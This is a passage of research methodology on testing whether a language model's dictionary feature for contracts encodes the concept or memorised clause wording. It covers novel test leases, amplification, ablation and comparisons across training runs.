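Researchers testing a contract feature should write the plain-language leases themselves, because published examples may be in the training text. A Spanish version of a standard contract would not avoid this problem, since the model could have memorised the same clause in both languages. Each lease also needs a near match that is not a contract, such as a letter in which the owner lets a friend stay for free. If the feature is equally active on both, it may track housing rather than contracts.

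The next step is to amplify the feature while the model writes about something unusual, such as two neighbours who want to swap violin lessons for firewood. If the model repeats the clause about state law whatever the prompt, the feature probably triggers fixed text. If it sets out how much firewood each lesson is worth and what happens when a lesson is cancelled, that is better evidence that the feature represents a concept. The researchers should compare this text with what the model writes without amplification and with random features amplified by the same amount. They should also search the training data, where they can, for long passages that match the terms the model wrote.

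Researchers can then ablate the feature and test whether the model can still complete standard clauses and work out who owes what in a plainly worded agreement. Losing only the first ability would suggest that the feature represents memorised wording, while losing only the second would suggest that it represents the concept. Losing both would be harder to interpret because reciting a clause might depend on the concept, just as a memorised answer about Adam depended on knowing his mentor.

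The researchers should repeat the tests on dictionaries from several training runs. With small models, they could also control the training text by training one model on contracts that repeat the same clauses and another on contracts that each use different wording. They could then look for a contract feature in both. If a feature passed the plain-lease test only in the second model, repeated wording had probably replaced the concept in the first, at least in its dictionary.
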